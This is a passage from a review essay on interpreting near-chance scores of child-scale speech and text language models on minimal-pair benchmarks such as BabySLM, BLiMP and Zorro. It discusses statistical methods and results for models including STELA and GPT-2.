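These figures come from the first version of the paper, dated 2 June 2023. Lavechin and colleagues posted a revision six days later. The front page of their code repository lists no correction.

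Item sampling cannot explain the 9.7-point gap. The development set has about 18,000 pairs and the test set about 72,000. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.4 points. If all the pseudo-words for a given word always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be the number of words. The standard error would then be about 0.9 points, and the gap would still be more than ten standard errors.

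The voices are a more likely cause of the gap. The development set uses two voices, and the test set uses the other eight. The phoneme LSTM, which receives no audio, scores almost the same on both sets, which suggests that their words are about equally difficult. If STELA's accuracy varied between voices with a standard deviation of 6 points, a gap this large would occur about one time in twenty. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it would be ordinary.

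Both STELA models scored clearly below 50% on the development set, so they must have ranked the pseudo-words above the real words more often than not. This can't be explained just by the two development voices being hard to understand, because that would pull scores towards 50%. Perhaps these voices pronounce invented forms in a way that happens to suit STELA's discovered units. The syntactic task uses the same voices but only real words, and STELA's development and test scores on it differ by less than a point.

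This explanation is a guess, and a mistake in the calculation or the table could also explain the result. Tuning on the development set would not explain it, because tuning normally raises development scores. The repository contains the trained models and the test items, so anyone could settle the question by scoring each voice separately.

Lavechin and colleagues describe STELA's 56.8% as close to chance. If we count only the variation between items, 56.8% is far above chance and the 47.1% is far below it. Weighting the ten voices equally gives 54.9%, but without a score for each voice we can't calculate a confidence interval that accounts for variation between voices. The 56.8% is weak evidence that STELA had learned some words.

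### When an average hides the result

BabySLM's syntactic score is the average of a model's scores on six phenomena. A model that scored 70% on two of them, 50% on two and 30% on two would average exactly 50%, and adding more pairs would not reveal that four of the scores differ from chance. Reporting the scores separately would, because with 1,000 independent pairs per phenomenon, 70% and 30% are each more than 12 standard errors from 50%.

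One can also test all six at once by dividing each score's distance from 50% by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up:

Σ ((score − 50%) / SE)²

For a guesser, this sum averages 6 and exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time. For the model above, it is 640, or 133 if the pairs overlap as much as in the noun example. This shows that the model isn't guessing, though fixed preferences for certain words or word orders could produce the same pattern without any knowledge of grammar.

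Similarly, the noun–verb order pairs brought the score of Lavechin and colleagues' LSTM down to 45% when it was trained on about 75,000 words. If the other five phenomena averaged 50%, noun–verb order must have been at 20%.

Two influences can also cancel within a single pair. Ku and Pierrehumbert built a spot-the-word test with 4,129 pairs of a real word and a pseudo-word. They call 2,000 of these pairs "inverted" because the pseudo-word has more typical sound sequences than the real word. They trained a model on 10 million words of phonemes without word boundaries. On ordinary pairs, it scored 94.2% when the real word was a single token and 81.9% when it had several tokens, but it scored 50.6% on the inverted pairs. The average over all pairs would have been around 70%.

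Ku and Pierrehumbert conclude from the inverted pairs that the scores reflect familiar sound patterns more than knowledge of words. But a scorer that used only their measure of sound patterns would get 0% on those pairs, because the measure favors the pseudo-word in every one. The model's 50.6% is therefore unlikely to be the result of guessing. The model probably had some knowledge of words, which raised the score about as much as its preference for familiar sound patterns lowered it. Ku and Pierrehumbert also suggest that the two effects can cancel. They trained each model with only one seed, so we don't know how much the 50.6% would vary between seeds.

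### Testing many paradigms at once

Testing every paradigm separately can produce false positives. If a model guesses on all 67 BLiMP paradigms and we test each at the 5% level, we should expect about three scores to differ significantly from 50% by luck (67 × 0.05 = 3.35). If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 97%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 independent pairs per paradigm, this raises the score needed to count as above chance from 53.1% to 55.3%. Holm's method is less strict. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model were guessing. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/67, the next with 0.05/66 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the probability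 of making even one false claim. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false claims among the significant results, which may suit an exploratory search through paradigms better.

Chandrahas used Holm's method to correct for the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine large models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, and the largest of those three was 1.3 points. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas could not use per-question differences, which would probably have separated more of the models.

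Each correction makes real knowledge harder to detect. A child-scale model whose true accuracy on a paradigm is 54% will usually score below the 55.3% threshold, and that result is not evidence that the model was guessing.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "at chance"

A score of 52% on 1,000 independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 55.1%, so it does not differ significantly from either 50% or 55%. To claim that a model is at chance, a researcher has to rule out scores far enough from 50% to matter.

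Equivalence testing does this. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as ±2 points, within which a difference from 50% would be too small to care about. Two one-sided tests then ask whether the accuracy is significantly above 48% and significantly below 52%. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between 48% and 52%. Even if the observed score is exactly 50%, this requires

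1.645 × 0.5 / √n ≤ 0.02, so n ≥ 1,691

or about 1,700 independent pairs. Observed scores are rarely exactly 50%, so a model that really guesses needs about 5,400 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. Both numbers grow if the pairs overlap.

STELA scored 50.3% on BabySLM's syntactic test set after training on SEEDLingS. If all 8,640 pairs were independent, the 90% interval would be 49.3% to 51.3%, which is inside the margin. If the pairs overlapped as much as in the noun example, the interval would be 48.2% to 52.4%, which extends beyond it. Neither interval accounts for variation between voices or seeds. Even if the model passed the test, above-chance scores on some phenomena could be cancelling out below-chance scores on others.

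The margin also has to suit the question. The phoneme LSTM scored only 55.1% on these pairs, so a ±2-point margin could dismiss a speech model whose gain over chance was more than a third as large. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the scores can make almost any result pass. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) compares designs over ten seeds and finds that they differ by less than a point on BLiMP, which is similar to the variation between seeds. It calls them "benchmark-equivalent" but explicitly does not claim formal equivalence, because nobody had fixed a margin, such as ±1 point, in advance.

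Another approach is to calculate a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed score if the model guesses, divided by the probability of that score under a stated alternative. The table shows Bayes factors for 1,000 independent pairs under two alternatives. In the first, the true accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and in the second, anywhere from 50% to 60%.

| Observed score | Against 0–100% | Against 50–60% |
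|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 5 |
| 52% | 11 | 1.3 |
| 54% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

When guessing is compared with the broad alternative, a score of 52% looks like good evidence for guessing only because that alternative includes accuracies such as 5% and 95%, which almost nobody expects from these models. The same score provides almost no evidence either way when guessing is compared with the narrower alternative, which is more realistic for child-scale models. A Bayes factor is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which alternative it uses.

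### How strong the preferences are

Accuracy records only which string in a pair is more probable. The margin also records by how much:

margin = log P(correct string) − log P(incorrect string)

Miller shows that rounding a model's probabilities of answering correctly to right or wrong discards information, tripling the variance of the scores if those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Using margins instead of accuracy can likewise make small effects easier to detect. For example, if margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, accuracy is 54%. Detecting this difference from chance with 80% power takes about 790 independent pairs if we test the mean margin and about 1,240 if we test accuracy.

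Margins also help explain a score of 50%. If nearly all of them are close to zero, the model barely distinguishes the two strings. If half are strongly positive and half strongly negative, the model clearly distinguishes the strings but favors the wrong one half the time, and comparing the two halves may reveal words or structures that separate them.

The mean margin cannot replace accuracy, because a few large values can dominate it. If a model has a margin of −1 on 60% of the pairs and +5 on the rest, its mean margin is +1.4 but its accuracy is 40%. White and Arase found a mild mismatch between the two measures in large models when they rebuilt BLiMP with rarer words. From the most common words to the rarest, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 0.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.6, while both models' mean margins rose slightly.

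## Near-chance scores in models trained on speech

After training on 1,024 hours of home recordings, STELA scored 49.5% on BabySLM's word pairs and 50.3% on its sentence pairs. American children hear that much speech in one to three and a half years, and by the age of three they know many words and hold simple conversations. To find out why the scores were so low, Lavechin and colleagues also trained models on cleaner speech and on transcripts. Their results suggest that noise in the recordings explains much of the low word score. The results are less informative about grammar, because even models trained on phoneme transcripts of this much speech score not far above 50% on the sentence pairs.

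### From sound to numbered units

The first of STELA's three parts, the network that takes in raw audio, learns by contrastive predictive coding. It turns each hundredth of a second of audio into a vector z (a list of numbers) and summarizes the audio so far in another vector, c. From c it predicts the vectors for roughly the next tenth of a second. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

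loss = −log [ exp(z_true · Wc) / Σ exp(z · Wc) ]

Here W is a matrix that turns the summary c into a prediction, and the sum covers the candidate continuations. The loss is small when the prediction matches the true continuation much better than it matches the false ones.

What the network learns depends on where the false continuations come from. If they came from other people or other rooms, the network could reject them by voice or echo without learning anything about speech sounds. Nguyen and colleagues, who developed the design, took the false continuations from the same speaker. Lavechin and colleagues also took them from nearby moments in the recording, when the background noise is likely to be similar.

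The clustering algorithm sorts the network's vectors into 50 groups, and the LSTM that follows learns to predict the next group number.

Clustering loses information, and Nguyen and colleagues measured the loss with the ABX test. The test compares two recordings of a short sound sequence, such as "bit", with a recording of a similar sequence, such as "bet". The representation passes if the two recordings of "bit" are closer to each other than to "bet". For a single speaker in clean recordings, clustering raised the error rate from 3.4% to 6.4%.

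The sequences of units are also long and variable. Dunbar, Hamilakis and Dupoux (2022), in *Self-supervised language learning from raw audio*, put the average phoneme at about 70 milliseconds, or seven units, so a word with five phonemes takes about 35 units. If each unit had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of being the same in another recording of the word, the two sequences would match completely only 17% of the time (0.95³⁵). By contrast, a phoneme transcript made with a pronunciation dictionary represents every "cookie" identically.

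### The same speech as audio, phonemes and words

With Providence, Lavechin and colleagues could change the format and keep the conversations the same. They also trained STELA on audiobooks.

| Model | Training material | Hours | Lexical | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | SEEDLingS home recordings | 1,024 | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| STELA | Providence audio | 128 | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| LSTM | Providence phonemes | 128 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
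| LSTM | Providence written words | 128 | | 65.1% |
| STELA | audiobooks | 1,024 | well above chance | 52.8% |

On the word pairs, the model trained on phonemes scored almost 19 points higher than the one trained on audio. Neither the choice of conversations nor the amount of speech can explain this gap. Switching to phonemes removes background noise, differences between speakers, and variation in pronunciation. It also shortens the input from about 46 million units to roughly 4 million phonemes, and the phoneme model receives the test items as transcripts instead of synthetic speech. The comparison therefore shows that STELA's difficulty comes from working with sound, but not which aspect of sound causes it.

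STELA's score of 56.8% is doubtful, since the same model scored 47.1% on the development set. Even if the score is accurate, it may not reflect knowledge of words. Ku and Pierrehumbert found that in 58.1% of BabySLM's development pairs, the real word has more typical two-phoneme sequences than the pseudo-word, so a model that had learned only which sounds tend to follow each other could score about that much.

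Lavechin and colleagues also trained the models on smaller parts of Providence. The phoneme LSTM needed at least 16 hours of speech, or 150,000 words, to rise above chance on the word pairs. After that, each doubling of the data produced the same gain. STELA stayed close to chance throughout, though its score seemed to rise between 32 and 128 hours. It might therefore improve in a similar way but need much more data to start, and Lavechin and colleagues suggest that more recordings like these could raise its lexical score.

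The 16-hour threshold probably depends on the network as well as the data. Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *IPA CHILDES & G2P+*, trained small GPT-2 networks of several sizes and settings on phoneme transcripts of CHILDES. With 80,000 words, or about 8.5 hours at Providence's rate, the highest score on BabySLM's word pairs was 65.8%. Reporting only the highest score makes the result somewhat optimistic, but is unlikely to explain all of the 16 points above chance. A different design might also lower the threshold for speech.

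On the sentence pairs, the word LSTM's score dropped early to 45% because of misleading patterns in which words occur together. Lavechin and colleagues report no such drop for STELA. A drop would have been a sign that STELA could recognize some recurring words, even if it had learned their order incorrectly. Without one, there is no evidence that STELA had reached even that stage.

### Audiobooks and home recordings

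STELA's lexical accuracy rose strongly when it was trained on 1,024 hours of audiobooks instead of home recordings. This is the most useful control because the model, the number of hours and the spoken test items stayed the same. It shows that STELA can do better than chance on BabySLM's synthetic words, so the 49.5% can't be due to a broken test, a design incapable of the task, or the amount of data alone.

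However, audiobooks differ from home recordings in more than noise. Audiobook readers speak close to the microphone in long, carefully articulated sentences, while much of the speech in SEEDLingS is distant and comes in short turns. The vocabulary also differs. A clear reading voice is more like the synthetic voices in the test, so audiobooks could help STELA learn more words or just prepare it better for the test voices.

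One way to separate these explanations would be to retrain STELA on the same audiobooks with household noise and echo added. This would change the recording quality but not the words or sentences.

Comparing the two sets of family recordings is less helpful. STELA did better with 128 hours of Providence than with 1,024 hours of SEEDLingS, which fits the idea that clean speech matters more than quantity. But Providence has six families rather than 61, most of its speech is addressed to the child, and human annotators marked its utterances, whereas software found those in SEEDLingS. The difference in scores is also only 7 points, and less than 2 on the development set.

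Audiobooks had much less effect on grammar, where the score rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. If the 8,640 test pairs overlap as much as those in the previous section's noun example, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so 52.8% is a little over two standard errors above chance, before accounting for variation between voices or training runs. Lavechin and colleagues conclude that learning syntax from speech requires more powerful networks.

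### Clean test voices after noisy training

Lavechin and colleagues suspect that STELA's units depend too much on things other than language. The same vowel might get one unit in a quiet bedroom and another next to a running tap. A word would then have a different sequence of units in each setting, and the LSTM would have few repeated sequences to learn from. If so, the model really had not learned the words.

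Another possibility is that the units were fairly consistent within the home recordings but the synthetic voices produced sequences that were rare in training. The model might then have learned some words as they sound at home but failed to recognize them in the test.

Lavechin and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend the test. They point out that infants have no trouble generalizing from everyday speech to the controlled speech of laboratory experiments. They regard this ability as part of learning a language and argue that researchers should test models for it too.

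This is a good answer if the question is whether STELA learns as an infant does, because a model that can't recognize "cookie" in a clear voice after a year or more of speech is a poor model of a child. But the answer doesn't settle whether STELA learned any words as they sounded in its training data. Measuring how much lexical information home recordings contain would require test items that sound more like those recordings.

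Synthetic voices can cause another problem for grammar tests, because some differences that are clear in writing are hard or impossible to hear. In French, for example, "il mange" (he eats) and "ils mangent" (they eat) sound the same. *GSLM2* (2026), which presents a speech model tested in several languages, uses an audibility filter to remove such pairs before synthesis. In BabySLM, "The prince needs the princess" differs from its ungrammatical partner by one consonant, which a model trained on noisy speech could easily miss. This can't be the main reason for STELA's 50.3%, though, because noun-verb agreement is only one of the six phenomena, and the other five change the word order or a whole word, such as "himself" to "herself".

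### Where accuracy is lost between phonemes and sound

Nguyen and colleagues' results on the word test sWUGGY and the sentence test sBLIMP help show which steps reduce accuracy the most. They trained several language models on units from 960 hours of audiobooks, and others on phoneme transcripts of the same recordings. The models included an LSTM and BERT, a larger masked network.

| Input to the language model | Language model | sWUGGY | sBLIMP |
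|---|---|---|---|
| Units from an acoustic network trained on 6,000 hours | LSTM | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| Units from an acoustic network trained on 100 hours | BERT | 70.5% | 54.6% |
| Units from an acoustic network trained on 6,000 hours | BERT | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| Phonemes, repeated every hundredth of a second | BERT | 91.9% | 63.2% |
| Phonemes, once each | BERT | 97.7% | 66.9% |

Repeating the phonemes to make the sequences as long as a speech model's, while keeping every label correct, lowered the lexical score by about 6 points. Replacing the correct labels with discovered units lowered it by another 16. On the sentence pairs, the two steps lowered the score by about 4 and 7 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the quality of the units, not the length of the sequences. The split is approximate because Nguyen and colleagues also changed how much of the input they hid from BERT at a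 time.

The choice of language model also affects scores. With the same units, BERT scored 9 points higher than the LSTM on words and 3 points higher on sentences. STELA uses the LSTM, so its scores probably underestimate what speech models could learn from the same recordings.

Two of the three speech models in the table exceed child-scale data because their acoustic network was trained on 6,000 hours of speech. The BERT that used units from the 100-hour network had its language-model training limited to 960 hours of speech and scored 70.5% on words. A speech model can therefore score far above chance on a word test with a child-scale amount of speech, provided the speech is clean and the test words come from the same kind of material. This BERT had about 90 million parameters and took two days to train on 32 graphics processors.

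Good units alone do not ensure good word scores, however. Dunbar and colleagues list later entries to the same challenge, including two from Johns Hopkins University that scored only 50.9% and 48.6% on sWUGGY. Their ABX error rates were about 3.5%, close to the 3.3% of the best 2021 baseline, which scored 75.5% on sWUGGY. These systems could distinguish similar sounds but didn't score real words above pseudo-words. The correlation between ABX and word scores was 0.52 across all entries and 0.85 in a more controlled comparison of systems with matched language models.

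The same two entries scored 52.1% and 52.8% on sBLIMP, about the same as the LSTM in the table. A system that could not distinguish words from pseudo-words probably had not learned grammar. A score of 52% or 53% on sBLIMP may therefore come from small differences in sound between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which Nguyen and colleagues could not balance completely. The best entry by the end of 2021 scored 80.3% on words and 59.9% on sentences, a result that is harder to explain by such differences.

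### Phoneme models as a positive control

If every model scored near 50% on BabySLM's sentence pairs, the pairs themselves might be at fault. In *From Babble to Words*, Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) provide a positive control, a system that shows the test can detect the relevant knowledge. They trained GPT-2 networks on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus in eight formats. The network that read single phonemes with no gaps between words, the format closest to speech, scored 87.8% on BabySLM's word pairs and 83.9% on its sentence pairs. With word boundaries, the scores rose to 89.6% and 90.5%. The highest score on the sentence pairs, 94.9%, came from a network that read ordinary spelling one character at a time.

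A network can therefore answer the pairs from a stream of phonemes, but the input format still had a large effect. A network that read chunks of several phonemes as single tokens, with word boundaries, had a lexical score of 67.3% instead of 89.6%. Goriely and colleagues trained only one network for each format, but a 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to the random seed alone.

They also found that sentence tests can give misleading scores when the input has no punctuation. Some ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP could begin a longer, grammatical sentence, so the test works only if the model can tell that the sentence has ended. Adding an end marker to every test sentence raised the phoneme networks' BLiMP scores.

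This result is a limited control for STELA. The networks received the test items as phonemes, so the result doesn't show that anyone can pass the spoken version of the syntactic test. The networks also learned from 100 million words, which would take almost 11,000 hours to say at Providence's rate. Goriely and Buttery's networks, which also read phonemes without word boundaries, are a better guide to what is possible at child scale.

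| Words of training text | Approximate hours of speech | Lexical | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 8.5 | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| 500,000 | 53 | 72.9% | 54.3% |
| 1.8 million | 190 | 77.4% | 55.6% |
| 5 million | 530 | 80.3% | 58.3% |
| 100 million (Goriely and colleagues) | 10,700 | 87.8% | 83.9% |

The lexical and grammar tests give very different results. A phoneme model scores well above chance on the lexical test after only a few hours of speech, so a speech model that scores 50% has not learned something the phoneme model has. Much of the gap may be knowledge of common sound sequences rather than words, since three-phoneme sequences alone would give a score of about 70%.

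Syntactic scores stay below 60% up to 5 million words, even though each is the best score from several networks. At the lower end, a score like 52.6% could come from picking the best of several networks that were only guessing. STELA's 50.3% on Providence is only about 5 points below the expected score of a network with perfect phoneme recognition after the same 128 hours, so it is very weak evidence that speech poses any special difficulty.

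The same score after 1,024 hours of SEEDLingS, or about 9.6 million words, is somewhat more informative. A phoneme model trained on that many words would probably score a little above 58%. A speech model that had learned half as much grammar as the phoneme model would score at least 54%, and STELA scored well below that.

Word boundaries are one reason grammar is hard to learn from phonemes. The LSTM scored 10 points higher with written words, which are already separated. Providence therefore contains enough evidence to learn some of this grammar, but a model that starts from sound must first find the words.

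### Prosody

Phoneme transcripts leave out prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, which infants use to find the boundaries of words and phrases. Speech models have access to prosody, which could in principle make up for some of the difficulty of working from sound. A phoneme model's score therefore isn't strictly an upper limit for a speech model's score.

Ku and Pierrehumbert tested whether prosody helps phoneme models. They trained BERT networks on plain phonemes, on phonemes with phrase-boundary markers, and on phonemes with markers for both phrase boundaries and rising or falling tones. They predicted the markers from the text with a parser and a network trained on radio news, and used no audio.

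Adding boundary and tone markers didn't help with recognizing words. On ordinary word pairs in which the real word had several tokens, the network trained on 10 million words scored 81.9% with plain phonemes, 79.9% with boundaries, and 80.0% with boundaries and tones. With 100 million words, all three versions scored between 80% and 81%.

The markers may have helped the networks learn word meanings. Ku and Pierrehumbert tested whether a network represented a word such as "cow" as more similar to another animal than to a related thing such as "milk". With 10 million words, the network with both kinds of marker was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the network with plain phonemes. The network with both markers also scored higher with 100 million words, by a smaller margin. But the test had only 300 items, so each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and each network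 was trained only once.

Ku and Pierrehumbert think that real prosody would help more than their estimates of it did. This is plausible, since text alone doesn't show how someone said a sentence. Their study therefore leaves open how much a model trained on audio could gain from prosody.

With plain phonemes, accuracy on their "inverted" pairs, in which the pseudo-word has the more typical sounds, fell from 50.6% after 10 million words to 39.6% after 100 million, although the larger run also used a larger network. If speech models behave the same way, higher scores on ordinary word pairs could partly reflect better knowledge of English sound patterns. Neither BabySLM nor sWUGGY controls for three-phoneme sequences, so neither can be used to measure this effect.

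### Speech models since 2023

Räsänen reviews a 2025 study in which Lavechin and colleagues trained STELA on 50 to 3,200 hours of audiobooks in English or French. They built the word pairs from words in the training data and again used synthetic voices. After 50 hours, STELA was correct on 75% of ABX trials in its own language. After 3,200 hours, roughly the amount of speech a child has heard by the age of three, it was correct on over 81%, but its lexical score was still only about 63%. STELA did better on words that were more frequent in its training data, as one would expect if it had learned some of them as words.

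This result supports the 2023 finding that STELA can learn something about words from clean speech. But clean speech doesn't solve the whole problem, because at a simulated age of three the model still ranked the pseudo-word higher in more than a third of the pairs.

Newer designs do better, but mostly with more data. *SpidR* (2025), which introduces a faster way to learn speech units, trained language models on 6,000 hours of audiobooks, twice what even a child who hears a lot of speech has heard by age three. The models scored 81.7% on the sWUGGY pairs whose real words occur in LibriSpeech and 58.7% on sBLIMP, slightly below the best sBLIMP score from 2021.

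For home recordings, there is much less to compare. *BabAR* (2026), a study of phoneme recognition in young children's speech, reports only two known self-supervised models (models that learn from unlabelled audio) trained on day-long recordings from children. One was trained on 4,300 hours from American English-speaking families, and the other on 13,000 hours in many languages. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) describes the second, which is meant for working out who is speaking in such recordings. Either model could supply the units for a language model, but both have learned from more speech than a three-year-old has heard.

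No later speech model appears to have a published BabySLM score, so the 2023 result is still the best available measurement for home recordings. Lavechin and colleagues concluded from it that learning language from children's real experience "seems out of reach" for current speech models. Their evidence comes from one fairly small design trained on one collection of recordings. HuBERT, the design behind the 13,000-hour model, had produced some of the best sWUGGY scores by the end of 2021, but nobody seems to have trained it on a child-scale amount of home recordings and tested it on BabySLM.

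## Near-chance scores in models trained on a few million words of text

Many text models trained on a few million words also score near 50% on some tests, even though they don't have to find words in a stream of sound. The same models often improve clearly on other tests, so their low scores don't mean that they have learned nothing.

### Twenty families and four tests

Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families in an earlier release of BabyView. The largest family supplied 725,600 tokens and the smallest 1,170, and half of the families supplied fewer than 41,000. They trained one model on each family's transcripts, four on mixtures of families, each cut to the size of the largest family's data, and one on all 2.8 million tokens. They repeated this with two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT and five seeds, for a total of 500 training runs.

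Every model was given four tests, including Zorro, the set of grammar pairs with child-friendly vocabulary, and a test of word similarity. The word similarity test checks whether words that people rate as similar also have similar representations inside the model. Its score is a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the word pairs are ranked in the same order by similarity in the model as in people's ratings.

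The other two tests, COMPS and EWoK, use pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. COMPS tests whether a model can apply what it has learned about a category to a made-up member of that category. For example, "A wug is a robin, so a wug can fly" should be more probable than "A wug is a penguin, so a wug can fly". EWoK tests basic knowledge of physical, social and spatial relations. After "The ball is under the table", "The table is above the ball" should be more probable than "The table is below the ball". Both examples are invented for illustration.

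Feng and colleagues kept a test item only if every token in it occurred somewhere in the 20 families' transcripts. Each cell in the table gives the average score of the single-family models, then the score of the model trained on all the families.

| Model | Zorro | COMPS | EWoK | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55.2% → 67.1% | 50.1% → 50.5% | 50.2% → 50.1% | 0.05 → 0.15 |
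| GPT-2 mini | 55.9% → 62.7% | 50.1% → 50.4% | 50.0% → 50.1% | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| GPT-BERT base | 57.8% → 67.0% | 50.0% → 50.9% | 50.1% → 50.0% | 0.04 → 0.17 |
| GPT-BERT small | 56.9% → 63.6% | 50.0% → 50.5% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 0.05 → 0.09 |

Training on twenty times as much text raised Zorro scores by 7 to 12 points and COMPS scores by less than a point. EWoK scores did not change.

The starting points on Zorro are harder to interpret than the gains. GPT-BERT base averaged 57.5% when trained on data from one of the ten families with the least text, and 58.0% when trained on data from one of the ten with the most, which had about 18 times as much. After training on one family's 3,457 tokens, or roughly 20 minutes of speech, it scored 61.8%. It can hardly have learned much grammar from so little text, so for this model a Zorro score in the high fifties probably reflects the tokenizer, the scoring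 method or shortcuts in the test. An untrained network's score would help to check this, but Feng and colleagues don't report one.

GPT-2 small shows a different pattern, averaging 52.8% when trained on the ten smallest family datasets and 57.6% on the ten largest. More text made no clear difference among the ten largest, where the model scored 58.7% with 101,000 tokens and 58.1% with 726,000. It reached 67.1% with 2.8 million tokens, so a researcher who had only the family datasets might have wrongly concluded that Zorro scores level off below 60%.

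Some of that last gain may come from vocabulary. The filter used the combined vocabulary of all 20 families, so a single-family model could face test words it had never seen. The model trained on all the families had seen every test word at least once.

The small gains on COMPS may be more than luck. GPT-BERT base averaged 50.9% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, which puts the average about eight standard errors above 50%. But all the seeds used the same text and the same items, so a preference for certain words would produce the same result every time. Even if the gain reflects knowledge, it amounts to fewer than one more correct answer per hundred pairs than guessing would give.

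Differences between families on COMPS also look like noise. Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of the transcripts, such as their size and how often people asked questions, and used them to try to predict the models' scores. For GPT-2 mini, the features explained about two thirds of the variation in Zorro scores. For COMPS, the predictions were worse than guessing the average score, whichever model they used.

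The word-similarity results suggest that the models were learning something about meaning that COMPS did not detect. The correlations are weak, and Feng and colleagues chose the best layer of each network, which slightly inflates them. Still, three of the four designs rose to between 0.13 and 0.17. COMPS requires more than encoding that robins and penguins are similar. A model also has to encode what each bird can do, connect the invented word with the bird, and apply the bird's property to that word. Failing at any of these steps would leave it near 50%.

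### Whether COMPS and EWoK can respond

To see how scores change with more text, Feng and colleagues also trained the four designs on 10 million to 200 million tokens of TinyDialogues, a collection of conversations between children and adults written by GPT-4. On all four tests, each doubling of the data raised scores by roughly the same amount. They used only one seed for each data size and report the scores only in plots, but the upward trend on every test means that scores on COMPS and EWoK can improve as models of these sizes learn more.

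The reason the BabyView models stayed flat is less clear. Feng and colleagues found that the slopes for the two kinds of data differed in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test. They suggest that synthetic dialogues are richer and more varied than real talk with children. One TinyDialogues example contains the line "The box is empty so I'll fill it up!" A parent at home is more likely to say something like "Let's try to put it on", because parent and child can both see what "it" is. A text model can learn about boxes from the TinyDialogues line but very little about the world from the parent's sentence.

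The amount of text could also explain the difference. The largest BabyView training set has 2.8 million tokens, while the smallest TinyDialogues set has 10 million. If COMPS scores stay flat up to a few million tokens and then start to rise, the slopes would differ even if both kinds of text were equally useful. GPT-2 small's Zorro scores followed this pattern. Training on 2.8 million tokens of TinyDialogues would separate the two explanations.

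### What models learn from ten million words

On BLiMP, 10 million words is enough for a high score. Bazin and colleagues collected results for several designs:

| Model | 1 million words | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa, a reduced RoBERTa | 59% | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, winner of the first BabyLM Challenge | | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-2 | | 66% | 75% |

One paper gives two figures for GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words, 81% in the text and 71% in a table. Păpușoi and Nisioi measured about 79%, which supports the higher figure.

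ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words did better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so the choice of network matters as much as a large increase in data. A low score from one design is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the necessary information.

ELC-BERT did much worse on MSGS, another test in the first BabyLM Challenge. Researchers fine-tune a model to label sentences, then check whether it has used a surface feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a", or a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Scores run from −1, for a model that always follows the surface feature, to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical feature. ELC-BERT scored −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million. Most entries in the first challenge had negative scores, and the organisers dropped MSGS the following year.

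MSGS measures which feature a model tends to use, so a model could have learned the grammatical feature perfectly and still score zero or below. A zero on MSGS therefore differs from guessing on minimal pairs, and the same network can score 80% on BLiMP and almost exactly zero on MSGS without contradiction.

Bazin and colleagues also conclude that models do most of their learning in the first 10 million words, and that contrasts that are weak at that point improve little by 100 million. Results on a harder set of pairs, described below, support this for one kind of sentence but not for others.

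### Yes/no questions

English speakers turn "The dog who has seen a boy did try" into the question "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" by moving "did", the main clause's auxiliary (helping verb), to the front. A learner might instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence, "has". Both rules give the same result for simple sentences such as "You can spell your name", and children rarely hear sentences for which the rules give different results. Linguists have therefore often used this case to argue that children must have an inborn bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

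In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, excluding the children's own speech. They trained each architecture with ten random seeds. Both architectures predicted held-out CHILDES text better than a 5-gram model. On each kind of contrast in Zorro, most of the ten runs scored above 90%, but at least one scored near 50%.

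They then gave each network six versions of a question to choose from. They made these by placing either the first or the main auxiliary at the front, and by deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither from its original position. For the sentence about the dog, three of the six were:

- "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", which is correct.
- "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", which moves the right auxiliary but fails to delete it.
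- "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one.

Guessing among the six choices would select the correct question 16.7% of the time. The LSTMs and the transformers both chose the correct form less often than almost any other, and most often chose the kind of question that begins "Has the dog who has seen". Two of the six forms put the main auxiliary at the front and leave the first auxiliary in place. Together, these accounted for 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

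Yedetore and colleagues emphasise that the networks chose a question based at least partly on word order more than 70% of the time. Four of the six options are of this kind, so a guesser would choose one 67% of the time. The networks' clear preference for one particular option is better evidence that they were not guessing. The only mistake in that option is that "Has" does not fit "try", eight words later. The option also repeats "has", and networks often give a higher probability to a word that has just occurred. The networks did not prefer the correct form, but part of their preference for the wrong one may be unrelated to any rule for questions.

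Yedetore and colleagues offer two explanations for why the same networks did well on Zorro. Yes/no questions may be harder to learn, or choosing from six options may be a stricter test than choosing from two. A later study tested questions in pairs and still found low scores.

### PoSH-Bench

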